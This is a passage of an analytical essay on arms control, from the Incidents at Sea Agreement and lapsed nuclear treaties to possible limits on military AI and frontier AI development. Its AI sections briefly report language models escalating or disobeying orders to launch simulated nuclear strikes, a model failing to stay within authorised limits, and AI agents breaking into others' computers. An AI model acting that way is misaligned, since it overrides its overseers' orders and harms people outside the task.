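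At the first yearly review, in Washington in 1973, Vice Admiral Blackie Weinel told his delegation to show no interest in secrets and to accept that the Soviet side might sometimes be right, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016). The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes the agreement's success partly to the fact that the officers at these meetings might later have to apply the rules at sea. In 1983 John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said that when the Americans complained about a pattern of harassment, it stopped. The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

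The reviews continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS Harlan County. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting, but a Pentagon lawyer replied that it was the proper place to complain, and the delegation went to Moscow. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that the Americans declined the usual lavish entertainment and that their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan.

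According to Pedrozo, incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years. But most of what historians know about the reviews comes from American officers. McKinney complains that Winkler used almost no Russian sources, so we can't tell whether Soviet admirals thought the Americans were usually at fault.

Admirals sometimes wanted more restraint than their governments did. In 1988 the Reagan administration sent two warships through Soviet waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships rammed them. At that year's review of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which covered only the high seas, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin agreed with his Soviet counterpart that such voyages were needlessly provocative, and he recommended that the United States back off.

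The Soviet navy also had a selfish reason to protect the agreement, which gave it direct dealings with its American counterpart that the Soviet army didn't have. Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China partly because he thought the prestige of such dealings might win the Chinese navy a larger share of the defence budget. He also objected that between 2005 and 2009 most of the harassment of American ships off China came from civilian agencies, which an agreement between navies wouldn't cover.

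### Gas in the Second World War

Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why Britain and Germany didn't use gas on each other. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro found this explanation incomplete. His *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) compares gas with two other kinds of attack that both countries had reason to avoid, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Each side could retaliate for those too, yet restraint on both had collapsed within about a year.

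Legro's explanation is military culture, the beliefs about how to fight that each service had built up in peacetime. The German navy believed in submarine raids on shipping, and Britain's Royal Air Force believed in bombing an enemy's homeland. Neither country's army was very enthusiastic about gas. German officers wanted fast-moving campaigns, and gas slowed troops down. Armies that disliked the weapon also prepared badly to use it, which gave them another reason to hold back.

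Some British evidence supports him. In June 1940 Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed using gas against a German landing. Officers on his own staff objected, but Winston Churchill liked the idea and Britain prepared to do it. In July 1944 Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to study gas attacks on Germany, and they advised against them. He gave up, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

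The main objection is that armies did use gas when the victim couldn't retaliate. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China. When Churchill's chiefs of staff advised against using gas in 1944, their reasons included German retaliation. But the United States didn't use gas against Japan in 1945, when Japan could have done little to retaliate.

A service's culture is also hard to separate from an accurate judgement about a weapon. Both armies had used gas heavily in the First World War, and it hadn't won the war for either. Fear of retaliation probably made using gas first seem too risky, and few soldiers pressed their leaders to use it anyway because they had a low opinion of it.

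### Biological weapons

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, after the first full review of American policy on them in many years. He said that they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The weapons acted too slowly to be much use in battle, and might harm the side that used them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it did not want to draw attention to a cheaper weapon that poorer countries might copy. Protests over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam made the decision more attractive politically.

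The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons, while Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, wanted to end the programme. The chiefs put up little resistance and lost. The weapons had no important place in war plans, and no service had organised its career paths around them. Research on defences against biological weapons continued.

Britain had already proposed the treaty that became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The treaty has no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted this because they had given up the weapons anyway and doubted that anyone else would find them very useful.

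The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme in secret. Much of the work took place in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed how large the programme was, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted it had existed.

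Soviet leaders may have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. But the programme also served people inside the system. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biologist, helped persuade the leadership in the early 1970s that modern genetics could produce better weapons, and his field, which had suffered badly under Stalin, got money and protection. Many Soviet diplomats who defended their country's record apparently knew little about the programme. The two governments had signed the same ban even though their advisers had reached opposite conclusions about whether the weapons were worth having.

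### What services give up

Armed services tend to give up weapons and practices they find useless or can't control, and to defend those they value. The American and Soviet navies stopped staging mock attacks on each other but kept their submarine operations free of rules. Armies that expected little from poison gas seldom asked to use it.

The argument for this pattern becomes circular if we treat giving up a weapon as proof that a service didn't value it, so the evidence has to come from what officers wrote and bought beforehand. The pattern also has exceptions. American admirals valued battleships highly in 1922, and the navy's senior advisory board wanted a much larger fleet than the Washington treaty allowed. Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, overrode them because Congress and the public wanted to save money. So politicians can limit a weapon that a service values, but they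 need strong support elsewhere.

### Where military AI falls

Restraint looks easiest in nuclear command, because no general wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake or take away his authority. Even the Soviet designers of Perimeter, a system built to order retaliation if an attack killed the leadership, left the final step to officers in a bunker. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who commanded American nuclear forces, said AI should help with decisions but never make them.

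The Pentagon plans to link its sensors and commanders through one network, with AI sorting the incoming information. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the plan includes nuclear command and communications. A president could keep sole authority to launch while AI systems determined which warnings he saw and how urgent they looked.

Autonomous weapons are much more useful to militaries. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can find its own target doesn't need the link. Pentagon rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders a lot of discretion. China told a UN meeting in 2022 that it would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition was so narrow that few armies would want the weapons it covered, such as systems that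 nobody can stop once they start.

Cyber operations are valuable but hard to control. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine around the world and hit Russian companies too. Russia continued its cyberattacks afterwards. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not steal commercial secrets by computer to benefit their own companies, but the agreement did not restrict ordinary spying. If AI agents attack targets nobody chose, commanders may become more cautious, but they may also demand better agents.

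Planning is probably the hardest function to limit, because staff officers can use much the same AI software for logistics, intelligence summaries and target lists. Still, experiments suggest reasons for caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found that some newer models disobeyed orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. These models are old, and simulations are weak evidence of how officers would use such advice. But a general who saw similar results from a current model would have a professional reason to keep it away from important decisions.

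*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's review of dozens of articles by Chinese defence specialists, found that many of them also worried that AI systems were unreliable, easy to deceive or likely to escalate a crisis. These worries could support a narrow agreement even between armed forces that both want more AI.

The 1972 agreement worked partly because the people who met each year commanded the ships. A Treasury secretary and a vice premier have led the American-Chinese talks on AI, and private companies run many of the systems most likely to cause an incident. An agreement between the two armed forces would not cover those systems, just as one between navies would not have covered China's civilian patrol ships.

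### Political upheaval as an opening

If the balance of opinion inside a government matters, a change in who holds power should matter too. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that uncertainty about what a new leader wants makes arms control more likely, though one might expect rivals to wait until they know. She tests the argument on about 225 agreements she has collected since 1713, including those that winners imposed on losers, and on cases such as the INF Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal.

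In her argument, the effect of upheaval depends on what a state believed beforehand. If it trusted its rival to hold back, the two may have relied on an informal understanding. A coup or a new cabinet makes the state less sure, so it hedges by asking for a written agreement with some exchange of information. If it was confident that its rival would cheat, it had no reason to sign anything. Upheaval then gives it some hope that the rival will comply, and it may risk an agreement, but only with intrusive inspections.

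Some invented payoffs show how this works. Having no agreement is worth 0.

| | If the rival is sincere | If the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Informal understanding** | 5 | −20 |
| **Agreement with light reporting** | 4 | −6 |
| **Agreement with intrusive inspections** | 2 | −1 |

Let s be the chance that the rival is sincere. The informal understanding is worth 25s − 20, light reporting 10s − 6, and intrusive inspections 3s − 1. A state that puts s at 95% should rely on the informal understanding. If upheaval lowers s to 80%, it should ask for light reporting. A state that puts s at 10% should sign nothing, but if s rises to 40%, inspections become worth trying, even though the state still thinks its rival will probably cheat.

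Vaynman uses the INF Treaty as her main example of such a risk. In September 1987 Ronald Reagan's advisers argued about how much inspection the treaty needed, because they couldn't agree on whether the new Soviet leaders meant to keep it. Soviet advisers had also noted Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales, and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts helped produce the treaty.

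The other explanation is that Mikhail Gorbachev was different, and that American officials gradually noticed. Vaynman would reply that they couldn't have known this at the time. That is fair, but Gorbachev's concessions during the talks gave them better evidence than the arrival of a new leader alone. Upheaval also often leads to little change. The Korean armistice came four months after Joseph Stalin's death, but the superpowers agreed to no limits on nuclear weapons for another decade.

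On this theory, Beijing only has to become less sure that Donald Trump's view of AI is unchanged, and his sudden talk of "joint guardrails" may have had that effect. Washington has less reason to question its existing view of China, where Xi has led since 2012. Two governments that expect each other to cheat would also need intrusive inspections, and for AI these face the transparency-security trade-off.

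### AI companies that ask for a slower race

Some of the people building advanced AI say they want to build it more slowly. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

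Employees had been more alarmed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt, though he could still be wrong.

A company that sincerely wants to slow down may still race if its competitors do. Suppose two companies can each delay a model for three months of extra testing. Delaying costs a company $1 billion in sales but saves it $2 billion in expected accident losses. If only one delays, it also loses $4 billion in business to the other.

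| | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | +1, +1 | −3, +4 |
| **A releases now** | +4, −3 | 0, 0 |

The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both should welcome a fine of more than $3 billion for releasing early, because it would end the dilemma. They can't easily arrange such a penalty themselves, since competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. They need the government to make the rule or at least permit it.

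Companies have supported limits on their own products before. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, publicly backed international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the substitutes. The limits still helped protect the ozone layer, so a selfish motive doesn't show that a rule is bad.

Safety rules can favour large companies over small ones, so outsiders have a reason to read the details. If a rule costs every company $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and half the revenue of one with sales of $100 million. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Developers who give away their models' weights have similar suspicions, since a licence that requires control over every copy would put them out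 of business. The economist Bruce Yandle used the term "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who support a rule on moral grounds and those who profit from it. The term refers to American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which pleased both preachers and illegal sellers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a weak test of both theories. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and the reported terms don't limit how fast anyone may build. In the example above, a promise without a fine leaves each company better off releasing early. An honest auditor might still help, because rivals and customers would be more likely to find out if a company cut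 corners.

OpenAI gave up something more substantial when it shelved the October release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests, according to a September Reuters report citing *The Wall Street Journal*. This looks like real restraint, but OpenAI's agents had already broken into other people's computers, so the company also had lawsuits and regulators to think about.

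In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An AI company might sincerely want to slow the training of new models and still sell the armed forces existing ones for any use. An agreement among American companies to slow down would not bind Chinese companies, which would have more time to catch up.

### Telling motives from what people give up

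The programs that armed services cancel are better evidence of what they want than their governments' promises. The services could also play the same war game with and without AI planners. If the staffs with AI won easily, officers would probably resist limits on it. If the AI kept starting wars nobody had ordered, they might ask for limits themselves.

The kind of rule a company supports can help reveal its motives. A rule that applies only to the largest training runs burdens the leading companies and spares small ones, so a leading company that lobbies for it is probably not trying to keep newcomers out. A leading company that wants expensive licences for everybody deserves more suspicion. It would also be hard to accuse a company of protecting its lead if it called for a slower pace while it was ahead and still did after falling to third place, though by then it might want time to catch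 up.

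## Do such bargains last when power and leaders change?

A state that accepts a limit only out of self-interest has a reason to leave once its interests change. A government or company that calls for a slower race while it is ahead may change its mind when it falls behind. Power shifts, engineers invent new weapons and leaders lose office, so such bargains might not last long.

Some lasted surprisingly long. The ABM Treaty survived for 30 years and the INF Treaty for 31, both well past the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had signed them. But both have ended, and since New START expired on 5 February 2026, no treaty has limited the size of any country's long-range nuclear force.

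### How the treaties ended

George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left six months later. Russia was complying with the treaty at the time, as Perkovich notes in *No Losers*. American officials wanted to build defences against a few missiles from countries such as North Korea, which had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998. Many Republicans had wanted a missile shield since Reagan's time. Russia was also too poor to respond with a large build-up. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it didn't threaten Russia, and five months later he and Bush signed a new treaty to cut deployed warheads.

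The drawbacks became clearer later. The United States put 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, too few to stop a Russian attack, but Moscow worried about what might follow. In *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control*, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020) link several new Russian weapons to Moscow's belief that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons could undermine its deterrent. They report that Beijing has the same fear.

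The INF Treaty ended differently. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. The treaty bound only the United States and a few former Soviet states, while China had built a large force of land-based missiles in the forbidden range. Putin had complained in 2007 that Russia's neighbours were building such missiles. Donald Trump cited Russian cheating and China when he decided to leave, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

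New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors stopped their visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. The two governments extended the treaty for five years in 2021, the only extension it allowed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, blaming Western support for Ukraine, but said Russia would keep to the limits.

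In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). In January he said, "If it expires, it expires" (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). He wanted a better agreement that included more countries. After the treaty expired, he called it "badly negotiated" and said it was "being grossly violated", according to the German broadcaster DW (2026).

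His officials had more specific complaints. One told a conference in Geneva that Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons, which New START didn't cover, put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". In 2020 Acton and colleagues cited estimates of up to 2,000 such warheads for Russia and about 230 for the United States. The official also wanted limits on China.

| | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty | New START |
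|---|---|---|---|
| **How it ended** | US withdrawal, 2002 | US withdrawal, 2019 | Russian suspension, 2023; expiry, 2026 |
| **Technology** | Hopes for better interceptors | Cruise missiles that are hard to tell apart | New Russian weapons, some outside the limits |
| **Third powers** | North Korea, Iran | China | China |
| **Alleged cheating** | None at the time | A banned Russian missile | Refused inspections; perhaps too many Russian warheads |
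| **Politics** | Republican support for missile defence | Trump's dislike of existing treaties | War in Ukraine; Trump's wish for a better deal |

Several things changed in each case, so it is hard to say which one was decisive. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. He suggests that cheating is less risky for a government with no opposition parties or free press to expose it. He also thinks cheating may be a sign that the military balance has shifted against one side since it signed, and that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way.

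Worries about a third country contributed to the end of all three treaties. The two superpowers had been able to bargain with little regard for other countries, but this became harder each decade.

### The three-party problem

China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country. Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that it had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. It is also building an early-warning system and may have started keeping a few warheads on missiles in peacetime. They think these deployments are meant to strengthen China's ability to retaliate. Perkovich likewise cites fear of an American first strike as one reason for the build-up, though he thinks China also wants to stop the United States from coercing it.

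The United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000 warheads, according to the Business Standard's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first ever trilateral talks amid global tensions*. China has far fewer, so no simple rule looks fair to all three countries.

| Rule | United States | Russia | China | China as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5,000 | 5,000 | 620 | 12% |
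| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | up to 1,000 | up to 100% |
| Everyone cuts by half | 2,500 | 2,500 | 310 | 12% |
| Everyone removes 600 | 4,400 | 4,400 | 20 | less than 1% |
| China stops growing, the United States removes 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 620 | 21% |

An equal ceiling would let China build more nuclear weapons while the United States and Russia destroyed four-fifths of theirs. Equal percentage cuts would keep China at about an eighth of the others' level permanently, and might leave it with too few warheads to be sure it could retaliate. A bargain between Washington and Beijing alone would leave the United States well behind Russia.

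These totals include old warheads waiting to be taken apart. Kristensen and Korda put Russia's usable stockpile at about 4,400, which makes China's about a seventh as large. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either of the others has now, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). (SIPRI is a peace research institute in Stockholm.)

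The problem gets worse if governments want to match their rivals' combined forces. Perkovich writes that the United States feels it must be able to deter Russia and China at once, and if necessary defeat both. Suppose Russia has 1,550 deployed warheads and China has 1,000. The United States builds up to 2,550 to match their total. Russia then builds up to 2,550 to equal the United States, which now needs 3,550. Each round adds 1,000 warheads, the size of China's force, and no number satisfies both Washington and Moscow.

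Kenneth Waltz would have called this race pointless too, because a second-strike force can deter two rivals about as well as one. His argument probably holds as long as such forces stay secure, but governments have seldom acted on it.

States can also agree to unequal or mixed limits, as they did in 1922 and 1972. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has more launchers for long-range land-based missiles than either the United States or Russia, though far fewer warheads. An equal ceiling on those launchers would therefore restrain China first. Beijing might accept one if Washington limited missile defences in return, and Perkovich proposes talks on such a trade. Washington could offer limits on Golden Dome, the missile shield Trump plans to build, which SIPRI reports would cost an estimated $1.2 trillion.

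### The Shenzhen meeting

In February 2026 China's disarmament ambassador said his country would not join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage", and that the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals first. Nine months later Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. Their joint statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers United Nations reform, petroleum, the International Criminal Court and, last, nuclear weapons. The three countries promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but gave no date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

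Xi's statement called for countries to ban and destroy nuclear weapons over time. The Arms Control Association noticed that he did not repeat China's demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it would negotiate. He may have been signalling a change, or just being polite as the host. Trump's remarks to Fox News that morning make politeness the more likely explanation. Trump said that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. By this account, China still wants American cuts, but perhaps as part of a trade rather than as a condition for talking.

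Trump also said a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons, but that deep cuts would be hard for him. This is roughly the position of someone who accepts Waltz's argument but doesn't want fewer weapons than his rivals.

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the meeting a missed opportunity. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held regular nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results. The same five governments made a stronger statement in January 2022, which included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, but Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next month.

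Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would be simple and could start quickly, but it would have the same drawback for China as equal percentage cuts. China would probably want a time limit or something in return.

### Bargains that still pay

One explanation of why some agreements last is that both sides still gain from them after power has shifted. Suppose a treaty makes two states better off by 10 units in total, and they split the gain equally. Each year, events move one unit from one state to the other, with either direction equally likely. A state leaves when it has nothing left to gain. The treaty's average life in years is then the product of the two starting shares:

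5 × 5 = 25

If the total gain is 4 and is split equally, the bargain lasts an average of 2 × 2 = 4 years. If the total is 10 but one side starts with 8 and the other with 2, it lasts an average of 8 × 2 = 16 years. Bargains should therefore last longer when they are worth a lot to both sides and neither starts close to leaving.

The ABM Treaty fits the self-interest account well. By 2001 the United States no longer feared that Russia would respond to a small missile defense system by building thousands of new missiles, so it saw little benefit in staying in the treaty. The naval limits of 1922 also fit, because Japan came to resent its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

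New START fits less well, because its limits seem to have been useful to both sides when it expired. Six days later Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that Russia would respect them as long as the United States did. Ronald Reagan had similarly stayed within the main limits of SALT II until 1986, although he called the treaty fatally flawed and the Senate never approved it. In both cases the limits held without any legal duty to keep them, at least for a while, because neither side was eager to start a race in deployed warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that Russia might win the early stages of such a race.

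It is hard to know how well the United States and Russia are keeping to New START's limits, because satellite images can show silos but not how many warheads each missile carries. CISAC's *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START* cites an American assessment that Russia may have exceeded the limit of 1,550 warheads in 2024.

### Institutions that make it easier to renegotiate

In the example above, the two states could save their treaty by noticing the problem and agreeing on a new split before either had lost its whole share of the gain. The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international institutions help states do both. They give governments information about one another, make bargaining easier, and tie many issues together so that cheating on one puts the rest at risk. Institutions are also hard to create, so states may keep one that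 they wouldn't build again.

Keohane wanted to explain why rich market economies, most of them allies, continued to cooperate economically after the United States became less dominant. Nuclear rivals are a harder test of his theory, and the results are mixed.

The INF Treaty offers some evidence that inspections help such bargains last. The right to inspect ended in 2001, and American intelligence later said that Russia began developing a banned missile in the mid-2000s. But the permanent American inspectors had watched a different factory, so they might have missed the missile anyway. The treaty's special commission for disputes met about the missile in 2016 and 2017 but didn't resolve the issue.

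New START had a fuller system, with up to 18 inspections a year and thousands of notifications about missile movements. Those procedures stopped working three years before the numerical limits expired. An institution can make talking easier, but that helps little once a government has decided to punish its rival by refusing to talk. China did this in 2024, when it stopped nuclear talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan.

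Narrow arrangements have lasted better. The American and Soviet navies continued their yearly reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Acton and colleagues suggest that China, Russia and the United States warn one another before missile tests and space launches. American-Russian and Chinese-Russian agreements already existed when they wrote, but China and the United States had none. Such warnings take little effort and don't depend on who has more missiles, so a shift in power gives no country much reason to stop them.

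### Restraints built into weapons and governments

Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, puts less trust in promises. His *Bounding Power* (2007) draws on an old republican tradition in which people are safe only if institutions restrain both their neighbours and their rulers. He wants states to bind one another similarly, by arranging their forces and governments so that nobody can start a war quickly. The restraint should then be hard to undo, even for a leader who dislikes it.

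The physical part of this idea has worked fairly well. The United States had destroyed its INF missiles and their launchers, and didn't send a new land-based launcher for such missiles abroad until April 2024, nearly five years after the treaty ended. Perkovich puts the American and Russian strategic arsenals at roughly 4,000 warheads each, far below the Cold War peaks. Neither country has tried to rebuild its old stockpile, and doing so would be slow and extremely expensive.

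New START did much less to delay rearmament. It let the United States and Russia store the warheads they took off their missiles, so they could later put many of them back. An American official pointed this out the day after the treaty expired.

Restraints inside government have been weaker, at least in the United States. Joining a treaty requires approval by two-thirds of the Senate, but Bush left the ABM Treaty without asking Congress. Thirty-two members of the House sued him, and a judge dismissed the case. This makes treaties hard to join and easy to leave, which is almost the reverse of what Deudney would want. Perkovich adds that American politicians are now punished so heavily for compromising with rivals that few senators would support any agreement that Russia or China would accept.

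### Why non-use has lasted longer than limits on numbers

A fourth explanation for why such bargains last is that restraint can become a habit or norm that outlasts its original motive. Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, although eight more countries have acquired them and every treaty limiting their numbers has ended. Scholars disagree about whether non-use rests on a moral taboo or on prudence, but it is easier to sustain than a numerical limit for several reasons.

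The rule against using nuclear weapons is simple. Everyone would know at once if a bomb had destroyed a city, and a state can't break the rule by small steps. Limits on warhead numbers are harder to check, because governments can argue for years about whether a bomber counts as one warhead or ten, and a state can go from 1,550 warheads to 1,600 without anyone being sure.

Non-use doesn't depend on the balance of power either. If China doubles its arsenal, some states may think an equal ceiling is unfair, but all nine nuclear states can still refrain from using their weapons. They don't need to renew the rule every five years, and it restricts them little in peacetime, because they can keep building weapons. The first state to break it could expect terrible retaliation or, if its victim had no nuclear weapons, worldwide condemnation.

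In the autumn of 2022, when its army was losing ground in Ukraine, Russia tested the norm against using nuclear weapons. Putin hinted that he might use them, but he didn't. Xi publicly opposed nuclear threats that November, and Washington privately warned Moscow of severe consequences. Prudence and the norm probably both mattered, since Putin had to fear a strong reaction, and it would have been strong partly because others saw nuclear use as a special kind of act.

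The 81 years without nuclear use are good evidence against a risk of 5% a year, but they can't rule out a risk of 1%. The chance of going that long without nuclear use would be only about 2% if the annual risk were 5%, but about 44% (0.99^81) if it were 1%.

### Applying this to AI

AI capabilities change faster than diplomats usually work. The INF negotiations took six years. In the shifting treaty example, an equal split of 10 units lasted 25 rounds on average. If power shifts by one unit every month instead of every year, that treaty lasts about two years instead of 25.

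A ceiling on the computing power used to train an AI model also becomes weaker every year as training gets more efficient, so a treaty that set one would eventually stop working even if both governments still wanted it and neither cheated. Limits on warheads don't have this problem. A ceiling of 1,550 warheads allowed about the same destruction in 2026 as in 2010. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. At the faster rate, it would need about 28 in two years.

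Adjusting limits regularly could help a bargain last. Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote, without a new treaty. Two rivals can't outvote each other, but they could agree that the limit will fall by a fixed amount each year unless both decide otherwise. A government that refused to negotiate would then get a stricter limit instead of a weaker one. It could still leave the treaty, so this would work only while both governments thought the treaty was worth keeping.

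Washington and Beijing's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons resembles the non-use rule more than any other step they have taken so far. It is simple, requires little of either government and doesn't depend on who leads in AI. But outsiders can't see whether a government is keeping it. A promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems might be a better candidate for a lasting norm, because the victim would have some chance of detecting a breach. Perkovich thinks agreements not to attack particular targets may be the most that states can achieve in cyberspace, since they can't verify limits on cyberweapons.

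### The Closing Window

Governments can sometimes revive a lapsed nuclear treaty. Washington and Moscow could restore New START's limits next year, and inspectors could count the same kinds of missiles as before. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, argues that governments may not get a second chance with AI. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments that later decided to stop advanced AI would still be able to.

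The plan he wants to keep possible has four main parts. Governments would ban training runs above a set size, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that makes the size limit easier to evade, and check that other countries were doing the same. People could keep using existing models. He lists 15 developments that could make this plan harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each.

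| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Owners learn to fool chip monitors; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |
| **Difficult to reverse** | Chips spread to unknown places; more factories make them; developers train models across many small sites; research limits fail; society comes to depend on AI; war or new rivals prevent agreement |
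| **Almost impossible to reverse** | Training becomes more efficient; a new kind of AI needs fewer chips; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases one; a model spreads by itself |

Barnett's most important distinction is between training a model and running it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch far more places. Deleting it wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copies remain.

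He adds that governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. He therefore recommends measures that would not stop AI development: tracking chips now, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor them, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and exchanging information with China.

Preparing can be worthwhile even if governments may never want to stop. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they will, that preparation would raise their chance of succeeding from 30% to 60%, and that success would be worth 100. Preparation is then worth 0.2 × 0.3 × 100, or 6. These numbers are invented, but cheap measures such as chip records could easily be worth more than they cost.

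Restraint can still be possible when knowledge can't be unlearned. Physicists have known how to build an atomic bomb since 1945, yet most countries still have none, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. Barnett's argument therefore depends on whether chips remain a similar bottleneck. They won't for long if training keeps getting more efficient at anything like the rates he cites, but governments may have more time than he fears if the most dangerous abilities keep requiring the largest data centres.

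Some of his advice may also be self-defeating. He wants export controls to keep chip production concentrated, but American controls have given China a strong reason to build its own industry. He recognises that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and serious preparations for a ban would give them good reason to expect one.

He seems too hopeful about politics. His table classes refusal of inspections as reversible, and he cites the American-Soviet START treaties as evidence that rivals who distrust each other can accept intrusive checks. But the first START treaty took nine years to negotiate, and the two sides signed it in 1991, when the Cold War was nearly over. Russia refused inspections under New START until the treaty expired, which shows that a refusal that is reversible in principle can still last longer than the time available.

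### What would settle the question

The United States and Russia are now a test of whether nuclear limits can outlast the treaty that set them. If both stay near 1,550 deployed warheads for several years while China's arsenal grows, that would be good evidence that the limits still serve their interests, or that keeping them has become a habit. If Washington adds warheads and names China as the reason, the limits will have failed because of the three-party problem. Outsiders will have trouble tracking what happens, because the official data on deployed forces ended with the treaty.

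For AI, the useful test is whether small arrangements survive trouble in trade or domestic politics. The American-Chinese trade truce is due to expire by 10 January 2027, and Trump's party lost control of Congress in November. If officials keep reporting AI accidents to each other during a new tariff war, both governments probably value the reports for their own sake. If the reporting stops, it was more likely a favour between two presidents. A larger test will come in January 2029, when the United States gets a new president.

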